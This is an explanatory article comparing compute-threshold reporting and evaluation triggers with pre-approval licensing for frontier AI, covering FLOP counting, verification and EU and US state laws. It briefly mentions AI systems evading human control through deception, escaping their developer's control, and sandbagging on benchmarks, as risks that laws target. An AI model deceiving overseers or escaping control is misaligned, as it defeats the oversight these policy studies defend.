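# Compute and capability thresholds as triggers for reporting and evaluating frontier AI, compared with pre-approval licensing

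## What a regulatory trigger is and how it differs from a license

A regulatory trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a measured quantity passes a set figure. In the regulation of artificial intelligence, it usually requires the company developing a large model to notify an authority or test the model. The quantity is most often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under a licensing rule, by contrast, the company needs an authority's permission before it may train the model, or before it may release it. The United States and the European Union adopted the first compute triggers in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2026, members of the US Congress had also proposed licensing.

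### One model under four rules

Suppose a company is four months into training a new model when the running total of computing operations passes 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. What the company must do next depends on the kind of rule that applies at that threshold.

Under a reporting trigger, the company tells an authority that the training run exists, how large it is and perhaps how the company protects the model from theft. This only gives the authority information, so the company can continue training and release the model on the planned date.

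An evaluation trigger also requires the company to test the model, or have someone else test it, for abilities such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Bad results do not by themselves delay the release, although a company that went ahead regardless would be expected to explain its decision if harm followed. In practice, a reporting trigger can also lead to testing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examined an American rule that required companies to share test results but not to run tests. They expected the rule to push companies into testing anyway, because a developer with nothing to share would look irresponsible to the regulator.

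A trigger backed by a stop power lets the authority act on what it learns. The company still reports and tests, and it goes ahead on its own schedule unless the authority orders it to halt or restrict the model. Two proposals for such a power emerged in Congress in the summer of 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let it block unsafe ones.

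Under pre-approval licensing, the company may already be breaking the law. If the license covers training, the company should have applied before the run began, using an estimate of the total compute. Developers can calculate that estimate from the model's design and the amount of training data, and they have good reason to get it right because millions of dollars are at stake. If the license covers only release, the company can finish training but can't release the model until the authority approves it.

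These four arrangements range from reporting, the lightest, to licensing, the heaviest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) outlines how a government might move from lighter to heavier rules. It might first require notice of a planned training run, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval of the run. Likewise, it might start with companies' own test results, then require independent tests, and later have a regulator decide whether the model can be released. Some rules would fall between two steps. A rule that made a company wait thirty days after notifying the authority, then let it proceed unless the authority objected, would be a stop power with a delay, because the company would still not need anyone's consent.

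### The basic terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

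Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand A100s running constantly at that speed would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

10^26, sometimes written as 1e26, is ten times 10^25 and a hundred times 10^24. Using an optimistic 2024 price for renting chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Changing the exponent in a legal threshold by one therefore changes the threshold tenfold, and may change which companies the law covers.

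In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. According to estimates that Heim and Koessler drew on, such later improvements can raise a model's capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Two models trained with the same amount of pretraining compute may therefore differ widely in what they can do.

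Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. One request takes very little, but the inference compute of a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds refer to training compute, so a developer does not cross them by having many customers.

"Frontier model" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In everyday use, it means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, policy researchers who ran expert workshops on the question in 2023, distinguish this in *Regulating the AI Frontier* from another usage, which covers any model above a certain level of risk. They point out that only the everyday meaning changes as the field advances. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses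 the risk-based sense, defining frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A law aimed at the leading edge has to keep updating its threshold, whereas a law aimed at a fixed level of danger will cover more models every year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Each statute sets its own legal definition.

### Measure, duty and default

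Disputes about these rules often confuse three separate choices. The measure is the quantity that determines which models a rule covers. The duty is what a developer must do once its model is covered. The default is whether the developer may proceed if the authority never responds.

Heim and Koessler use a finer breakdown of five questions for a lawmaker: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value to set as the threshold, and what requirements to impose. Their list includes the default under "requirements". It should be listed separately because it is the only one of the three choices that always distinguishes a trigger from a license.

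The table applies the three choices to actual rules and proposals. Heim and Koessler describe the first two. The third is a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The last two appear in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

| Rule or proposal | Measure | Duty | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Report the run, security measures and test results | May proceed |
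| EU AI Act (2024) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | May proceed |
| White House order of June 2026 | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | None; developers can volunteer early access | May proceed |
| Framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Training compute | Give notice, evaluate, obtain a license | May not release |
| Proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Training compute, in tiers | Register and run benchmarks; in the higher tier, submit a safety plan and obtain a permit | May not train or release in the higher tier |

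The two licensing proposals use the same measure as the two reporting rules. A licensing system needs a threshold to determine who must apply, because without one, every student who trains a small model on a laptop would need a permit. If a dangerous model took only 10^24 operations to train, a reporting rule and a licensing rule set at 10^26 would both miss it. The objection that the number is arbitrary or out of date also applies to both systems.

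A reporting trigger and a license differ in how much they burden a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold. The trigger only requires the developer to fill in some forms, while a license makes it wait, possibly for months, for permission it should never have needed. For this reason, Heim and Koessler would match the strictness of a requirement to the quality of the measure that triggers it. They would pair crude measures with light, provisional requirements and keep burdensome, definitive ones for measures that track risk more closely. They consider training compute a crude measure because it is only loosely related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these relationships is tight. They therefore treat a compute threshold as an initial filter that picks out models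 for a closer look, and would use capability tests to decide what precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot substitute for one another.

A lawmaker could still require a license above a compute threshold, using compute to decide who must apply and capability tests to decide whether to grant the license. This is harder to justify than a reporting duty at the same threshold, because the developer must start waiting for approval before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

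The default also determines who is harmed when the authority is slow or understaffed. Toner and Fist mention a trigger from American finance, the rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. If nobody in government reads the reports, the money still moves. Drug regulation, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a model for licensing, has the opposite default. A company cannot sell a drug commercially until it has been through proper testing, so if the regulator falls behind, the drug stays off the market. In AI, an overworked licensing office would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, while an overworked office that only had the power to stop models would let both through. Which failure is worse depends on how likely and how severe the dangers are, and people who disagree about licensing very often start from a disagreement about those dangers.

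The default written into law may also differ from the one developers face in practice. The June 2026 order authorizes no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet six months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, a voluntary scheme had moved most of the way toward pre-release approval without any change in statute.

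### Where the idea came from

The modern debate dates from 2023. In July of that year, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting to keep regulators informed about development, and enforcement measures up to and including licensing. They suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify the relevant models, but thought licensing could be excessive for the systems of the day. OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Toner and Fist concluded from their workshops that reporting requirements were ready to put into law and that licenses to train were not. Governments largely chose reporting over licensing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute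 threshold, at 10^26 operations, which no model had officially reached by July 2024. The EU's AI Act followed in June 2024 with a threshold ten times lower, which several existing models had already crossed.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on taking office in 2025, and the federal government began to oppose state laws on frontier AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, nonetheless saw a consensus forming around a lighter duty for developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Licensing returned to the agenda in 2026. The House bill to shut down or restrict risky models came in July, after a cyber incident involving OpenAI, and the Senate draft followed in September. By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval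 before any advanced model is released.

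## How training compute is counted and checked

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the model's design, by multiplying the size of the model by the amount of training data, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Both calculations are simple. Deciding which activities to include in the total is harder, and it is harder still for anyone outside the company to confirm the result.

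### Counting from the model's design

For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service that Heim co-wrote. Training processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass traces the error in that prediction back through the model and takes about twice as many operations. Two per parameter carry the error signal to the previous layer,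 and another two calculate the correction to the parameter and add it to the running total.

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the developer should enter only the active parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and 15 trillion training tokens, the correct count is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24. Entering all 400 billion would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

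The formula also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in a passage. That part grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But Meta trained the model mostly on passages of around 8,000 tokens, and a developer that trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

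### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model's design:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In language model training, it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In a worked example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. If the run lasted 80 days (6.9 million seconds) at 40% utilization, both ordinary values for a model of this size, it used 16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 6.9 million operations, or about 4.5 × 10^25.

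The three estimates for this model are 3.8, 4.06 and 4.5 × 10^25. All are roughly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than half of 10^26, the threshold in California and in the revoked Biden order, so the choice of method makes no legal difference here. But an outsider who knew only the number of chips would be much less certain, because 60 days at 20% utilization would give 1.7 × 10^25 and 120 days at 60% would give just over 10^26.

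A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so using the wrong peak makes a compute estimate wrong by a factor of about two. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally regardless of format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches the same count in about half the time.

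Across 23 estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the size of training runs, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would reduce the typical error to about 18%. The European Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Two honest estimates of the same run can differ by more than that. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 is within the margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Errors of this size only matter for models close to a threshold, since the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

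### What goes into the total

The choice of what to count can have larger effects. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, for three reasons: the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring its compute each time would be burdensome. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% was the most they knew of for a large model. The second reason soon weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent around 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, according to the 2025 study, whose authors admit they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier.

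Both the EU and California count compute used in post-training. The European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model) also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

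The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it, such as exploratory research or a data-generation experiment whose results the developer discarded. By the same logic, an abandoned training run would not count unless the final model inherited its weights (the values of its parameters). Developers can also exclude safety testing, so testing a model more thoroughly does not push it over the threshold. More surprisingly, when a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the student's total, however much of the student's ability comes from the larger model.

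California's definition is much shorter. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or a margin of error. The singular "run" suggests that failed attempts don't count, but the text is not explicit.

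A single counting choice can make a large difference. For example, a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters, using 8 × 10^24 operations. It then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, keeps the best trillion, and trains the model on those. By the formula above, training on the kept trillion takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so generating all 10 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^24.

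| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone, as Heim and Koessler prefer | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and post-training | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus generating the data it kept | 8.8 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus generating the data it threw away, as the European Commission asks | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

The compute used to generate the discarded text is enough to put this model over the EU's threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, the exemption for public data would bring the total back down to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model would be just as capable.

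Generating data can take nearly all the compute in some kinds of training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. A rule for general-purpose models would not have covered AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, but developers have begun to train language models in similar ways.

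There is disagreement over how to count the compute of combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest of the ten, which keeps the new model under the EU's threshold, because joining models adds much less ability than their total compute suggests. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the combined weights, which comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, or nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would let a developer hide compute by splitting it among many similar models, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

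### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission's guidelines treat everything the original developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model, so the compute for that work is added to the model's total. Companies also often train other developers' models further. An unrelated company that modifies a model becomes the legal provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

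For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used 5 × 10^24 to modify the model would stay well below that. But if the company did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the guidelines would instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model already above 10^25. The same modification would then make the company a provider.

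The Commission chose a relative figure because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed amount would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission expected few companies to reach the one-third threshold in 2025 and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. If the developer of a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 operations adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is covered. If another company does the same reinforcement learning instead, the original developer's total stays at 9 × 10^24, and the second company does not become a provider because it has used only 22% of the original compute. The finished model is the same in both cases, but in the second case neither company has crossed a compute threshold. The Commission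 could still designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier model adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the 10^26 threshold after another 2 × 10^25. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and a company that only did the modification would have used far less than 10^26. AGORA's text does not make clear whether that company would have any duties. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

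### The case for compute as a first filter

Although the training compute figure depends on many arguable choices, Heim and Koessler defend using it as a first filter for deciding which models face legal duties. They argue that closer measures of danger, such as capability tests, take far more work, and that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. Similar filters already exist in other areas of regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full assessment.

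The most important claim behind compute thresholds is that compute tracks capability. It rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as training compute increases. Data from Epoch AI on 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, follow this pattern. Compute is a weaker guide to how well models perform tasks. After post-training, it correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. In one experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. This evidence supports using compute to identify the models likely to be the strongest overall, but compute is much less useful to a regulator worried about one particular ability, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen.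 The amount of compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling.

Compute is also useful as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, though how early the estimate becomes reliable is less certain. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer has a rough parameter count 3 to 12 months before training, better figures after trial runs 2 to 6 weeks before, and a firm plan in the last two weeks. They inferred this schedule from limited public information and the amount of money at stake, because companies keep their actual schedules private. A developer that trained one model continuously, with no clear start or finish, would have no point at which it committed to a firm plan.

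Training compute is cheap to measure because any company that spends millions of dollars on chips already tracks how it uses them. But complicated definitions reduce this advantage. Usage logs don't show how much compute each job used when two jobs share a chip, so a developer that wants to exclude certain activities from the count has to run them on separate hardware or calculate each stage's compute from the model's design. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advised against exclusions for specific techniques. The Commission's guidelines contain several such exclusions, including one for training the reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

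The last main claim is that outsiders can check compute without learning a company's secrets. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested those classifiers on customers trying to disguise their work.

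Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer might deliberately do badly on a benchmark, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. This is true of the compute a developer uses, but the developer can still lower the compute it reports, as the example of the published synthetic data shows.

### Checking a reported figure

Regulators rely on what developers tell them about training compute. Ansari looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify a reported figure. The methods below all start from a reported figure. Detecting training that a developer never declares is a separate, harder problem.

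The simplest check is whether the developer's own figures are consistent. A developer that crosses the EU's threshold must give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation. The Commission can also request documents on the model's design, the length of training and the energy used. It could use these to redo the count by the other method, or work backward from the electricity. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. This margin is generous, since a company that reported 9 × 10^24 for a run of 4 × 10^25 would pass. A company that made up a consistent set of figures would pass any test of this kind. The study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this would flag developers that had simply found a better training method too.

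Cloud providers' records offer a more independent check. They cover the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the network connections and the power drawn. Providers already collect this information for billing, and Ansari rates the method as usable now. However, the records give only an upper limit on training compute, which can be well above the actual amount. If a provider's records showed 16,384 H100s in use for 80 days, those chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That is over California's threshold, but at 40% utilization the same run would total only 4.5 × 10^25. A regulator would also need utilization data and a way to separate the final run from experiments on the same chips.

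Access to cloud providers' records is the greater obstacle. Erben and colleagues thought it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand them, and about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. The revoked Biden order had required American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. It would be easier for developers to voluntarily request the records from their cloud providers and pass them on as proof, but this would add little when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

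An inventory of chips could show whether a company owns enough hardware for the training run it describes. Unofficial inventories already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities. An official registry of every chip's location has only been proposed.

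Figures on how many chips a company owns are most useful for smaller companies. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and if it could use them all for one training run at 40% utilization, it would reach 10^26 operations in a little over eight days. Knowing that a company of this size has enough chips is almost no help in determining whether a given model exceeded the threshold. Counters on the chips would provide more direct evidence. The H100 already has some, but they were designed to find faults, and their readings can be tampered with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

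An auditor with access to a company's logs could settle much of this, including utilization and the treatment of discarded runs. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, though their main purpose was not to recount operations. A California State Assembly analysis describes them as checks on whether developers were following their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten list two more exacting methods among the proposals they surveyed: rerunning part of the declared training to see whether the results match, and cryptographic proof that a particular run produced a particular model. Ansari considers cryptographic proof one of the least mature tools available.

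Of these checks, whistleblowing has the strongest legal support, at least in California. Employees know things that billing records can't show, such as which runs the company left out of the total and why. Under SB 53, whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the developer, and once they make an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. These protections don't give the state a regular way to inspect the count when nobody comes forward.

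## What the law requires once a model crosses a compute line

A model's training compute determines which laws apply to it. The European Union and three American states now impose duties based on training compute, as a federal order did before it was revoked. None of these laws makes a developer wait for an authority to approve a model. Of the laws that remain, only the EU's requires a company to notify the government of each model that crosses the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, crossing it changes the company's legal status. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require a company with enough revenue to file a statement about itself before it develops such a model. Most of the other state duties apply later, when the company releases the model or something goes wrong.

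### The American order of 2023

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set three compute thresholds, two of which applied to the compute used to train a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. The other was 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. These models are far smaller than chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one.

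The third threshold applied to hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster in a single data center, with fast internal networking and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips running on 16-bit numbers, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilization, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The reports showed the government who could carry out a very large run, whether or not they had announced one.

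Companies that were developing a model above the threshold, or showed an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the order focused on three abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

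The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which makes it a crime to willfully withhold required information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order gave the department no power to stop a training run or a release.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it expected, within six months, to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a large enough cluster. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that decided in February to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June would have declared it in its first-quarter notice and answered questions about security in the spring. It could then have started training in June without the bureau's approval. The bureau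 expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, but state legislation still uses the 10^26 figure. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in the order. California and New York use the same number.

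### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market, wherever the company is based and however little it earns. The category is meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones available, and Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in it.

The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. For most large models, the developer learns this before the model meets the threshold. A developer that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows that it will pass 10^25, so the two weeks can begin before training does. A developer that expected to stop at 8 × 10^24 and then decided to extend the run past 10^25 would have two weeks from that decision.

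In the notice, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might present test results far below those of the leading models, perhaps because an experimental training method failed. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. Because the developer has to make the case, a regulator with little information does not have to prove the model is dangerous before the duties apply.

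The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the model's size, its results on benchmarks, the quality of its training data and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large effect on the market, but that alone does not determine whether it is designated. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

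Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The article doesn't define "undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release the model. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show that they comply in some other way.

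Once a developer has notified the Commission and done this work, it can release its model without waiting for a reply. But the Commission can later require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act therefore gives the Commission power to stop a model, in addition to requiring reporting and evaluation, although this power works mainly on models already on the market.

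The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that failed to send its notice in the autumn of 2025 broke the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Anything the Commission received in that first year came from companies that wanted to cooperate or expected enforcement later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

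### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, he asked three California scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles, which it summarized as "trust but verify", but endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their models, that employees who report problems have legal protection, that the state collect reports of harm, and that outsiders check what companies claim. SB 53 followed a year after the veto and took up the first three ideas. On outside checks, it only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties.

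New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with text that copies much of SB 53 word for word. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed a similar one on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

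All three states combine the compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that some duties apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

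Those duties are light. On or before the day it releases a model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most of this would fit on one web page, and the report need not include the compute figure. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

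A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The transparency report for a model must summarize that model's risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The company can choose the other schedule itself in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois.

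Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can afford this work. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the California legislature wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it in response to opponents, according to the California State Assembly, and at the same time excluded all models below the compute threshold.

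Revenue is a poor guide to danger, and investment does not count as revenue. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and face only the light duties. A subsidiary of a large company could not avoid the heavier duties this way, because the revenue of its affiliates counts. A start-up whose revenue grew from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would remain a small developer until January 2028, however powerful its models had become. The EU's duties depend only on the model, so they do not leave this gap.

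The penalty clauses further widen the gap between small and large developers, because in all three laws they apply only to large ones. If a start-up with $200 million in revenue released its model without a transparency report, it would break the law, but none of the penalty clauses would apply to it. California's whistleblower protections, which employees can enforce in court, do apply to small frontier developers.

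The three laws differ in their deadlines, the agencies they rely on and how they check compliance:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company filing from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
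| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
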